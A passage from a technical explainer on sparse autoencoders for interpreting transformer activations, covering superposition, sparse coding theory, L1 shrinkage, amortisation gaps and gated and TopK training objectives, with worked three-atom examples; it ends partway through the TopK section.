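# Sparse Autoencoders as Dictionary Learners for Transformer Activations

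## What sparse autoencoders are for

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary it has learned. Researchers use it in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. They hope the patterns will be easier to understand than the raw numbers, so that a person can tell what the larger network represents at a given moment, watch for particular content, or change one pattern and predict the result.

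Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models and many vision models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the list. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from its final value.

In each transformer layer, attention passes information between tokens, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. Each neuron in the MLP layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a simple function to it. The simplest common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Further weights combine the neurons' outputs into the correction that the MLP layer adds to the stream.

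An activation vector is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, or for one image patch in a vision model. In an MLP layer with 512 neurons, the vector has 512 entries, one per neuron, so it is a point in a space with 512 axes. The residual stream also has activation vectors, but its axes are not neurons in the strict sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture singles out, for instance by applying a ReLU to each one. If the architecture doesn't single out the axes, one could rotate them and reverse the rotation in the next set of weights without changing what the model computes.

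### Neurons with several meanings

The obvious way to study an MLP layer is to take one neuron, collect the texts that activate it most, and look for what they have in common. This works for some neurons, such as those in vision models that respond to curves and little else, but it often fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active therefore reveals very little about the text.

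Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. They disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are, and in 2026 some argued that most neurons had been interpretable all along.

One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activation vectors and letting the directions overlap. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. When one concept is present, the overlap makes concepts with neighbouring directions appear faintly present too.

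Concepts interfere with each other when there are more of them than dimensions. For example, if five concepts have directions spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart. When one concept is present with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, but the two neighbouring directions read about 0.31 each and the other two about −0.81. A ReLU with a small negative offset removes all four false readings, though it also lowers the true one. When two concepts that are not neighbours are present together, each reads only 0.19, while the absent concept between them reads 0.62. The scheme therefore works when concepts are sparse, meaning that they rarely occur together.

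Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They gave small networks artificial inputs, each of which was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each network had to compress the inputs into a shorter list and then recover them. When the inputs were rarely zero, a network with five inputs and two dimensions stored the two most important inputs at right angles and dropped the other three. When the inputs were sparser, it stored more than two, along overlapping directions. A version without the ReLU at the output never stored more than two.

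These networks are tiny and their data is synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from them to real networks. A polysemantic neuron is also not strong evidence for superposition, because it can arise in other ways. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that a network can represent all its concepts as directions at right angles to each other and still have polysemantic neurons, if those directions do not line up with the neurons.

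Bricken and colleagues found another reason neurons become polysemantic while trying to build language models without superposition. For example, a model could have a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions, even without superposition. In their experiments, models in which usually one neuron fired at a time still had polysemantic neurons. They gave up on changing the architecture and turned to analysing models after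 training.

### Writing an activation vector as a sum of atoms

If superposition holds even roughly, the neurons are the wrong axes to look at, and the layer contains more meaningful directions than it has neurons. Bricken and colleagues therefore write each activation vector as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Here x is the activation vector, and the bias b is a baseline vector that is the same for every input. Each d_i is a direction of length 1, and f_i measures how strongly that direction is present in x. The directions are also the same for every input, but the strengths change from token to token, and nearly all of the strengths should be zero for any one token.

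The dictionary is the full set of directions. An atom is one direction together with the part of the autoencoder that measures its strength; researchers also call it a "feature", "latent" or "dictionary element". An activation vector's code is the list of strengths for that vector. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the activation vector has dimensions, and its expansion factor is the ratio of atoms to dimensions.

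*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from earlier work on word vectors, in which the vector for "apple" equals 0.09 "dessert" plus 0.11 "organism" plus 0.16 "fruit" plus 0.22 "mobile&IT" plus 0.42 "other". The method produces only the directions and their coefficients, and people name the directions afterwards.

Finding the code is hard even when the dictionary is known. With 4,096 atoms and 512 neurons, it means determining 4,096 unknown strengths from 512 numbers, and infinitely many codes fit. Only the requirement that almost all strengths be zero narrows the choice. This is the problem studied in compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements. Its exact form is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, but good approximations exist. Searching for a sparse code can greatly reduce the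 width needed. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active concepts needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number active at once, while a sparse search can work with a width that grows in proportion to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one quick calculation. It has three parts:

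- The encoder subtracts the bias from x. For each atom it then takes a weighted sum of what remains, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU. In symbols, f_i = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)_i, where W_e holds the weights and b_e the constants.
- The hidden layer holds the results, one number per atom. This is the code.
- The decoder multiplies each atom's direction by its strength, sums the products, and adds the bias back. The directions are the columns of its weight matrix.

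An ordinary autoencoder has a narrow middle layer, which forces it to compress its input. A sparse autoencoder's middle layer is usually wider than its input and output (eight times wider with 4,096 atoms and 512 neurons), so it could copy its input without finding anything of interest. Training prevents this by rewarding accurate reconstruction and penalizing activity in the middle layer.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary learning methods before settling on the sparse autoencoder, which they call a weak algorithm. One reason was that it can be trained on very large datasets, in their case 8 billion activation vectors. The second was that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access, since a language model does not solve NP-hard problems between layers. An autoencoder's encoder is built much like an MLP layer and should have similar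 capabilities. The second reason rests on a plausible guess about what models can read from their own activations, for which they offer no proof.

Bricken and colleagues judge success by three criteria. A person should be able to describe the inputs on which an atom is active, changing the atom's strength should affect the model's output in a way that fits the description, and the atoms together should account for a good part of what the layer does. The autoencoder's training does not use the model's output, so effects on that output serve as a separate check. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a network is in some deep sense made of such directions or the directions are only a convenient description.

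### From natural images to language models

The idea of a learned sparse code comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked why certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to small, oriented edges. They treated an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, another name for atoms. Their algorithm searched for functions that rebuild each patch accurately while keeping most of the weights near zero. It solved for the best weights for each patch and adjusted the functions after every hundred patches.

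They ran it on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten pictures of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the 192 functions had become localised, oriented patterns at various scales, similar to those the cortical cells prefer, although nothing in the procedure specifies edges. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the main directions of variation in data, does not produce such patterns. The following year, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined the case that matters most for superposition, in which the code has more elements than the input has dimensions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place sparse autoencoders in this tradition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability.

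Language researchers adopted the method for word embeddings, which represent each word with a single vector regardless of context. Faruqui and colleagues in 2015 and Arora and colleagues in 2018 used sparse coding to split these vectors into components, and Subramanian and colleagues did the same with a sparse autoencoder.

Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the 12-layer language model BERT. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, they learned one dictionary for all the layers. Like Olshausen and Field, they alternated between solving for the codes and updating the dictionary, rather than using an autoencoder. This took about two days on one consumer graphics card.

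One of the atoms Yun and colleagues learned picks out "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". At the input to the first layer, the atom's strength is the same for the verb as for other uses of the word, but by layer 4 it separates them almost completely. A classifier using only this strength scored 96.5 on the F1 measure, which combines missed cases and false alarms, against 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to tag parts of speech. The result is striking because the method never saw a grammatical label, but it concerns one well-chosen word. Yun and colleagues present their method as typically overcomplete, while Bricken and colleagues later described the resulting dictionary as undercomplete, with fewer atoms than dimensions.

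Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published their toy models in September 2022 and proposed dictionary learning as one way to deal with superposition. Three months later Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried the simplest version they could think of and described it in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial 256-dimensional activation vectors, each combining about five of 512 known directions. To their mild surprise, it recovered the original directions when the penalty on activity in the code was within a certain range. A dictionary up to eight times larger than necessary still worked.

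The same report was much less conclusive about a real language model with six layers. Dictionaries of different sizes should agree if each has found the true directions, but the average similarity between best-matching atoms never rose above about 0.4. The report also suggested that a model of width 256 might contain more than 100,000 concepts. Sharkey later regretted giving that number, called the language-model results underwhelming, and suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. He estimated that the report advanced the field by between 0.1 and 4 months.

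Two teams then applied the method to language models in earnest. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, with Sharkey as supervisor and co-author. (The 2024 conference version lists the authors as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues.) The team worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which are 512 and 1,024 numbers wide.

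Then, in October, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP layer of their one-layer model, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. They credit Sharkey and his co-authors with Anthropic's decision to focus on dictionary learning, and on sparse autoencoders in particular, when this was one of several approaches it was exploring.

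## Replacing a limit on active atoms with a penalty

A sparse autoencoder gives a quick, approximate answer to an older problem: how to reconstruct a vector as well as possible from a limited number of atoms. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the atoms d1, d2 and so on, let x be an activation vector with the baseline already subtracted, and let z be a candidate code. The classical problem is

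minimise ‖x − Dz‖² over all codes z with at most k nonzero entries

Here ‖x − Dz‖² is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between x and its reconstruction. The number of nonzero entries in a code is its L0, so this is called the L0 problem.

### Why the exact problem is hard

If the active atoms were known, ordinary least squares would give their strengths. Choosing the atoms is hard because there are about 7 × 10^53 ways to pick 20 out of 4,096, far too many to try.

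Some problems with that many options have shortcuts, but a fast, exact method for sparse coding in general would also solve a puzzle known to be NP-hard. The puzzle is to decide, given 3k items and a collection of triples of those items, whether some k of the triples cover every item exactly once. In the sparse coding version, each triple becomes an atom with a 1 for each of its three items and a 0 elsewhere, and x is all ones. Any k atoms have 3k nonzero entries in total, so they can reconstruct x perfectly only if their triples cover every item without overlapping.

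Greedy methods look for a good code rather than the best one. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which Pati and colleagues published in 1993, first picks the atom most closely aligned with x, finds its best strength, and subtracts the scaled atom from x. It then picks the atom most closely aligned with what remains. After each pick it recomputes the strengths of all the atoms chosen so far, and it stops after k picks. It never drops an atom, so a poor early choice stays in the code.

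Pursuit requires a dictionary, and K-SVD, which Aharon and colleagues introduced in 2006, learns one by alternating between two stages. It first computes codes for all the training vectors with a pursuit method. Then it updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the vectors whose codes use that atom, subtracts the other atoms' contributions, and uses a singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the single direction and set of strengths that best fit the remainder. These replace the old atom and its strengths. The name refers to the K SVDs needed to update K atoms.

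### When a sparse code is the right one

Three atoms of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show what can go wrong. The inner product of any two is −0.5, and all three sum to zero.

How well sparse methods work depends on how much the atoms overlap. The mutual coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length 1. Suppose that x has an exact code with k nonzero entries, and that

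k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Then no other code with as few nonzero entries reconstructs x, and orthogonal matching pursuit finds this code. Donoho and Elad, among others, proved this classical result in the early 2000s. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a looser condition, that k times μ should be small, and explains that this helps because no small group of wrong atoms can then approximate a right one.

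For the three atoms, μ is 0.5 and the bound is 1.5, so the guarantee covers only one active atom. It can fail with two. Because the atoms sum to zero, d1 + d2 equals −d3, so the code (1, 1, 0) gives the same point as the sparser code (0, 0, −1). A ReLU rules out the sparser code because it never gives a negative strength. Every point in the plane lies between the directions of two atoms or along one of them, so it has exactly one code with at most two positive strengths and no negative ones.

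The bound is also restrictive for larger dictionaries. With 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, μ cannot be lower than about 0.041, so the guarantee covers at most 12 active atoms even if the directions are spread as evenly as possible. Learned dictionaries contain groups of similar atoms, and a single pair with an inner product of 0.5 lowers the limit to one active atom. Sparse methods often work well beyond the bound, because it has to hold for the worst combination of atoms.

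### The L1 penalty and the soft threshold

Instead of limiting the number of active atoms, one can charge for their total strength:

minimise ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The L1 norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty. Statisticians call this problem the LASSO. For a fixed dictionary it is convex, so any code that small changes cannot improve is a best code overall, and simple iterative methods can find one. Learning the dictionary at the same time is not convex, so training can still end in a poor dictionary.

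The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with one atom d of length 1. Let a be the inner product of d and x, which measures how far x extends in the direction of d. For a strength z of zero or more, the cost is

‖x − zd‖² + λz = ‖x‖² − 2az + z² + λz

Its slope with respect to z is −2a + 2z + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. If that value is negative, the cost rises from z = 0 onwards and the best strength is zero. So

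z = max(0, a − λ/2)

This rule, called the soft threshold, sets weak readings to zero, which makes the code sparse. A penalty on the squared strength would leave many small values in place, because its slope shrinks to zero as the strength does.

The same formula shows why an L1 penalty causes shrinkage, the systematic underestimate of atom strengths. The penalty lowers the strength of every atom above the threshold by λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a reading of 1 becomes 0.9 and a reading of 0.15 becomes 0.05, so weak atoms lose a larger share of their strength. Solving the problem more accurately does not help, because the shrunken code minimizes the penalized objective. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids shrinkage by refitting the strengths without a penalty, and later training objectives avoid it in other ways.

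Suppose λ = 0.2 and x = d1. The three atoms sum to zero, so every code of the form (1 + t, t, t) with t ≥ 0 reconstructs x exactly, and these codes differ only in their penalty. Their strengths add up to 1 + 3t, so the penalty is smallest at t = 0, which gives the code (1, 0, 0). Shrinkage then changes this code to (0.9, 0, 0), which lowers the sum of squared error and penalty from 0.20 to 0.19.

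For x = d1 + d2, the best code is (0.8, 0.8, 0), so each atom's strength falls by 0.2 instead of 0.1. The two atoms point partly against each other, and their sum is only as long as either one alone. Lowering both strengths by the same amount therefore adds less error than it would for two atoms at right angles, and the penalty reduces them further. If the atoms were 60 degrees apart, each strength would fall by only about 0.07.

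### One ReLU layer as a single step of a search

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, solves the L1 problem by applying the soft threshold repeatedly. It computes what the current code fails to reconstruct, measures how far that remainder extends along each atom, adds the result to the strengths, and applies the threshold again. In the three-atom example, one step can take the form

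z ← max(0, z + Dᵀ(x − Dz) − λ/2)

where Dᵀ(x − Dz) is the list of inner products between the atoms and the remainder. If the search starts from z = 0, the first step gives

z = max(0, Dᵀx − λ/2)

This is a ReLU layer whose weights are the atoms and whose biases are all −λ/2. Larger dictionaries generally need smaller steps, which scale down the weights and biases, but the first step is still a ReLU layer.

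For x = d1, one step gives the best code. The inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a bias of −0.1 gives (0.9, 0, 0). For x = d1 + d2, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so one step gives (0.4, 0.4, 0), while the best code is (0.8, 0.8, 0). Further steps raise both strengths to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.75, approaching 0.8.

One step fails here because each encoder unit depends on x only through its inner product with one direction. The inner product with d1 is 0.5 for both 0.5·d1 and d1 + d2, but the best strength is 0.4 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Later steps can tell the two apart because they account for what the other atoms already explain. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues prove a related limit in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). Their result applies to data with random noise in which each concept is either present or absent. If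 an atom is neither parallel nor at right angles to some other atom, no function of a single weighted sum of x always gives the correct probability that the atom is present.

The amortisation gap is the loss in quality from using the encoder's code instead of the best one. The name refers to doing the computation for the search once, in training, and spreading it over all later inputs. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

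An encoder with different weights can narrow the gap. With weights 0.6·d_i and a bias of +0.3, it still gives (0.9, 0, 0) for d1 and now gives (0.6, 0.6, 0) for the pair. The improvement depends on the inputs having strength 1. For 0.5·d1, this encoder gives (0.6, 0.15, 0.15), which is worse than the original encoder's output. The losses below include both the squared error and the penalty.

| Input | Best code | Weights d_i, bias −0.1 | Weights 0.6·d_i, bias +0.3 |
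|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | (0.9, 0, 0), cost 0.19 | (0.9, 0, 0), cost 0.19 | (0.9, 0, 0), cost 0.19 |
| d1 + d2 | (0.8, 0.8, 0), cost 0.36 | (0.4, 0.4, 0), cost 0.52 | (0.6, 0.6, 0), cost 0.40 |
| 0.5·d1 | (0.4, 0, 0), cost 0.09 | (0.4, 0, 0), cost 0.09 | (0.6, 0.15, 0.15), cost 0.18 |

No single ReLU layer can produce the best code for all of these inputs. Suppose the first encoder unit, with bias b, gives 0.9 for d1 and zero for d2 and d3. Because the atoms sum to zero, the unit's three values before the ReLU sum to 3b. The values for d2 and d3 are zero or less, so b is at most 0.3. The unit's values for the pairs d1 + d2 and d1 + d3 then sum to 0.9 + b, which is at most 1.2, so at least one of them is 0.6 or lower, while the best code has 0.8 for both.

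O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version. If N concepts, at least two of which can be active together, are compressed into fewer than N dimensions, an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU cannot recover every code, even when a sparse search could. In the proof, when only one concept is active, its own encoder unit must respond and every other unit must be at zero or below before the ReLU. When two concepts are active together, their contributions add up before the ReLU, so both strengths come out right only if neither concept affects the other's unit. The N units must therefore respond to N concepts without interference, which requires N independent dimensions, but the compressed vector has fewer.

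The theorem is about recovering every possible code perfectly, so an encoder may still do well on most inputs. O'Neill and colleagues point to earlier results showing that one layer can recover typical random codes if its weights start close to the right dictionary. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that simple inner products are accurate with high probability for any given set of active atoms with random directions, if the width grows in proportion to the number of active atoms times the logarithm of the dictionary size. The nearly quadratic growth that Shi and colleagues describe applies only to guarantees that cover every set at once.

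By a rough calculation, if 20 atoms of strength 1 are active in 512 dimensions and all 4,096 directions are random, interference typically shifts each reading by about 0.2. The active atoms have readings of about 1, and most absent atoms have readings close to zero, but about five absent atoms have readings above 0.6. A single threshold therefore classifies most atoms correctly, but not all. The difference between linear readings and sparse search is much larger for worst-case guarantees. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with a million concepts and 100 active at once, a sparse search needs about 920 dimensions and a linear reading about 20,000.

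### The two loss functions of 2023

A sparse autoencoder learns the dictionary and the encoder together by minimising a reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty over many activation vectors. The two teams that applied the method to language models in 2023 used slightly different versions.

Cunningham and colleagues let M be a matrix whose rows are the atoms, and used

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

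Here c is the code and x̂ is the reconstruction. The weights are tied, meaning the same matrix serves as encoder and decoder. Cunningham and colleagues tied them for three reasons: they expected the direction that detects a concept to be much the same as the direction that represents it, tying halves the memory, and it leaves no doubt about which direction to interpret. For MLP layers they also tried separate matrices, which kept more atoms alive.

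Bricken and colleagues used separate, or untied, matrices and a shared bias:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = (1/n)‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

In this version, x is the original activation vector, n is its number of entries, the columns of W_d are the atoms, and b_d is the baseline, which Cunningham and colleagues did not use.

In the three-atom example, the second encoder in the table requires untied weights because its weights are 0.6 times the atoms. If the weights had to equal atoms of length 1, only the first encoder would be possible. An untied encoder can also point its weights away from a similar atom to reduce interference. Bricken and colleagues viewed their encoder as a learned approximation to a multi-step search.

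Both teams fixed the length of each atom at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without making the code sparser. If an atom becomes ten times longer and its strength ten times smaller, the reconstruction stays the same but the atom's contribution to the penalty falls by a factor of ten. Repeating this for every atom would bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. With tied weights, the constraint also applies to the encoder, but Bricken and colleagues applied it only to the decoder.

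The penalty coefficients in the two papers are not comparable, because Cunningham and colleagues sum the squared errors over the entries of x, while Bricken and colleagues take their mean. (The formula in Bricken and colleagues' appendix looks like a sum, but a note below it specifies the mean.) Multiplying the mean version of the loss by n gives ‖x − x̂‖² + nλ‖f‖₁, so a coefficient of λ in the mean version has the same effect as nλ in the sum version. For a layer with 512 entries, 0.001 in the mean version corresponds to 0.512 in the sum version. The value of 0.00086 that Cunningham and colleagues used for several of their dictionaries corresponds to about 0.0000017 in the mean version.

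Even after this conversion, the same coefficient can have different effects in different layers. If all the activations in a layer doubled, the squared errors would quadruple while the strengths would only double, so the coefficient would have to double to keep the same balance. The average L0 and the reconstruction error are therefore more informative than the coefficient alone.

### Would a stronger method find the wrong atoms?

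Bricken and colleagues chose a weak method partly because it scales and partly because a stronger one might find features that the language model cannot access. If the second concern is justified, the encoder's weakness is an advantage.

O'Neill and colleagues argue that there is little reason to limit the encoder to one layer, since a transformer's activations come from many attention and MLP layers. They tested this on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, an open language model from 2019, with three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms each. The first had the standard encoder, the second had an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and the third used a 100-step search for each batch of data.

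For 500 random atoms from each dictionary, a language model wrote a description of what activated the atom. A second instance of the model then used the description to predict which new examples would activate the atom. The median F1 score was about 0.6 for the standard encoder and 0.83 for the encoder with the extra layer. The encoder with the extra layer also reconstructed the activations slightly better with fewer active atoms, although twice as many of its atoms were dead (22% against 11%). The iterative search scored about the same as the standard encoder, but O'Neill and colleagues suspect they had not tuned the search well.

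This is good evidence that a more powerful encoder need not produce atoms that are harder to interpret, but it does not settle Bricken and colleagues' worry. An atom can match a clear description of the text even if no later layer uses it, and a test based on descriptions would not distinguish such an atom from one that later layers do use.

Vompa raises the opposite concern, that a weak method might miss concepts the model uses. Other researchers have proved that transformers can implement iterative sparse coding across their layers, so a model might store concepts more densely than a one-step encoder can read. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and a trained model may not have learned them. Still, it undermines the assumption that a single ReLU layer is a fair measure of what a whole transformer can access.

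Interventions are a more direct test, because changing an atom that the model does not use should have little effect on its output. Vafaii and colleagues developed BeFOND, which has no encoder and searches for each code step by step, with overlapping atoms competing to explain the same activation. They compared it with several recent sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. BeFOND did better than all of them on RAVEL, which measures whether an intervention can change one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, without changing its other attributes. It also did better at detecting concepts from individual atoms.

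A stronger search that mainly found directions the model ignores would probably do worse on RAVEL, so the result is evidence against that worry. However, BeFOND also uses a different rule for learning the dictionary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder. Vafaii and colleagues note that earlier attempts to use iterative search on language models had mixed results.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to separate the two factors. They generated artificial activations from known directions and trained sparse autoencoders on them, holding out some combinations of concepts for testing. They then replaced the encoder with FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, and kept the learned dictionary. This barely improved the recovery of the original concepts. When they gave FISTA the true dictionary instead, it worked almost perfectly, even with 10,000 concepts. They concluded that the main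 problem was the learned dictionary, because many of its atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

Classical dictionary learning did better than sparse autoencoders when there were fewer concepts. With 100 concepts and 1,000 training examples, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly, and the sparse autoencoders did not catch up even with more data. But it also got worse as the number of concepts grew, and at 5,000 it did about as poorly as the sparse autoencoders. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the differences were small. Classifiers that used the classical method's codes averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for the sparse autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations.

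*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that most of the quality gap on two larger language models came from the encoder, and that using orthogonal matching pursuit with the same dictionary largely closed it. But the two papers measure different things. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* measures how well the language model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations, and better codes can improve those predictions even if the atoms do not match the true concepts. Its dictionaries also have far fewer learned values than ordinary ones, and the encoder's share of the gap was largest where the compression was most extreme.

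Vafaii and colleagues emphasise that errors in the encoder's codes also affect what the dictionary learns. In the three-atom example, training adjusts each atom in proportion to its strength times the remaining error. For x = d1 + d2, the best code leaves an error of length 0.2, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The one-step code leaves an error of 0.6, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If this pair is more common than the other two, both codes pull d1 and d2 towards each other, but the one-step code does so 50% more strongly, and replacing the encoder after training cannot undo this.

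The main argument for the weak encoder is therefore scale. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, the trained encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second on a single graphics card, while orthogonal matching pursuit processed about 13,000. At those speeds, one pass over the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used would take about 75 minutes with the encoder and a week with pursuit. But a stronger method may not need as much data. With about 524,000 atoms, BeFOND detected concepts as well as Google's published sparse autoencoders after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Google's.

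## Choosing the training objective

Most objectives introduced in 2024 keep the sparsity that an L1 penalty produces but avoid its shrinkage of activations. They differ in how they select the active atoms and in how training adjusts that selection.

Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and adjusts the weight to reduce the loss. The number of active atoms has no useful slope, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the same atoms active. The L1 penalty avoids this problem by penalizing the strength of each atom's activation, which varies smoothly. An objective that counts active atoms needs a different solution.

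### Weighting the penalty by the length of each atom

The two teams of 2023 fixed every atom's length at 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, dropped this constraint and put the length into the penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

Training cannot reduce the penalty by making an atom longer and its strength f_i smaller, because the penalty applies to the product f_i‖d_i‖, which measures the atom's full contribution to the reconstruction.

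Gradients pass through this loss as they do through the plain version. The ReLU leaves the gradient unchanged for active atoms and blocks it for inactive ones, so an input does not update the atoms that are inactive on it. The weighting does not prevent shrinkage, because the penalty for a single atom still subtracts λ/2 from f_i‖d_i‖.

Templeton and colleagues used this loss on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They scaled the activation vectors so that the average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, and set λ to 5. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the scaled vectors would have a length of about 64, and the penalty would reduce each strength by about 2.5. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million to 34 million atoms. In each, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained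 at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

### Gated autoencoders

In a ReLU encoder, each unit's bias sets both the reading at which the atom switches on and the point from which its strength is measured. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the conflict between these two roles with an imaginary concept that is present half the time. When the concept is absent, interference from other concepts makes the reading vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the reading varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

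A ReLU that switches on at 0 measures the concept correctly when it is present but also fires half the time when it is absent. If it switches on at 1 instead, it fires only about 16% of the time when the concept is absent, but a reading of 2 comes out as 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but distorts other readings, since 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3.

A gated autoencoder uses separate calculations for detecting an atom and measuring it:

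g = W_g(x − b_d) + b_g

f = step(g) × ReLU(W_m(x − b_d) + b_m)

Here step(g) is 1 where g is positive and 0 elsewhere, and the multiplication is elementwise. Each row of W_m is the matching row of W_g times a learned positive factor, so the gate adds only two parameters per atom. With these shared weights, the encoder is equivalent to a single layer that keeps each atom's full reading above a threshold and sets it to zero below.

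The step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so the reconstruction error gives no signal for adjusting the gate's bias b_g. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore train on three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_g‖²

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's readings. The last term measures the error in reconstructing x from those readings alone, so closing the gate on an atom needed for the reconstruction raises the loss. This second reconstruction, x̂_g, uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate readings don't affect the atoms. Performance fell when Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the copy.

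The comparison between the two designs used the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. Running the decoder twice adds up to 50% to the compute for each training step, so the ordinary autoencoder was given 50% more atoms to compensate.

| | Ordinary L1 | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in the dictionary | 196,608 | 131,072 |
| Average L0 | 27.8 | 12.3 |
| Loss recovered | 97.15% | 97.14% |
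| Scale of the reconstructions (1 means no shrinkage) | 0.879 | 0.997 |

Loss recovered compares the language model's prediction loss when it runs on reconstructions with its loss when zeros replace the activations. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that, even at 97% loss recovered, both autoencoders increased the prediction loss from 2.54 to about 3.03. The gated version was still clearly better, since it reached about the same loss with fewer than half as many active atoms.

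Correcting the strengths accounts for only a small part of the gated autoencoder's gain over the L1 autoencoder. In a one-layer model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained L1 autoencoder and learned a new scale and offset for each atom. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap. The L1 penalty evidently also produces worse directions, which rescaling cannot repair. The gated atoms were not clearly easier to interpret than the L1 atoms. In a blinded study, raters scored them 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

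### TopK and the return of the hard limit

TopK autoencoders restore the limit that the L1 penalty had replaced, that at most k atoms may be active, inside a network that gradient descent can train. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the design for image classification, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied it to GPT-2 Small and GPT-4:

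f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

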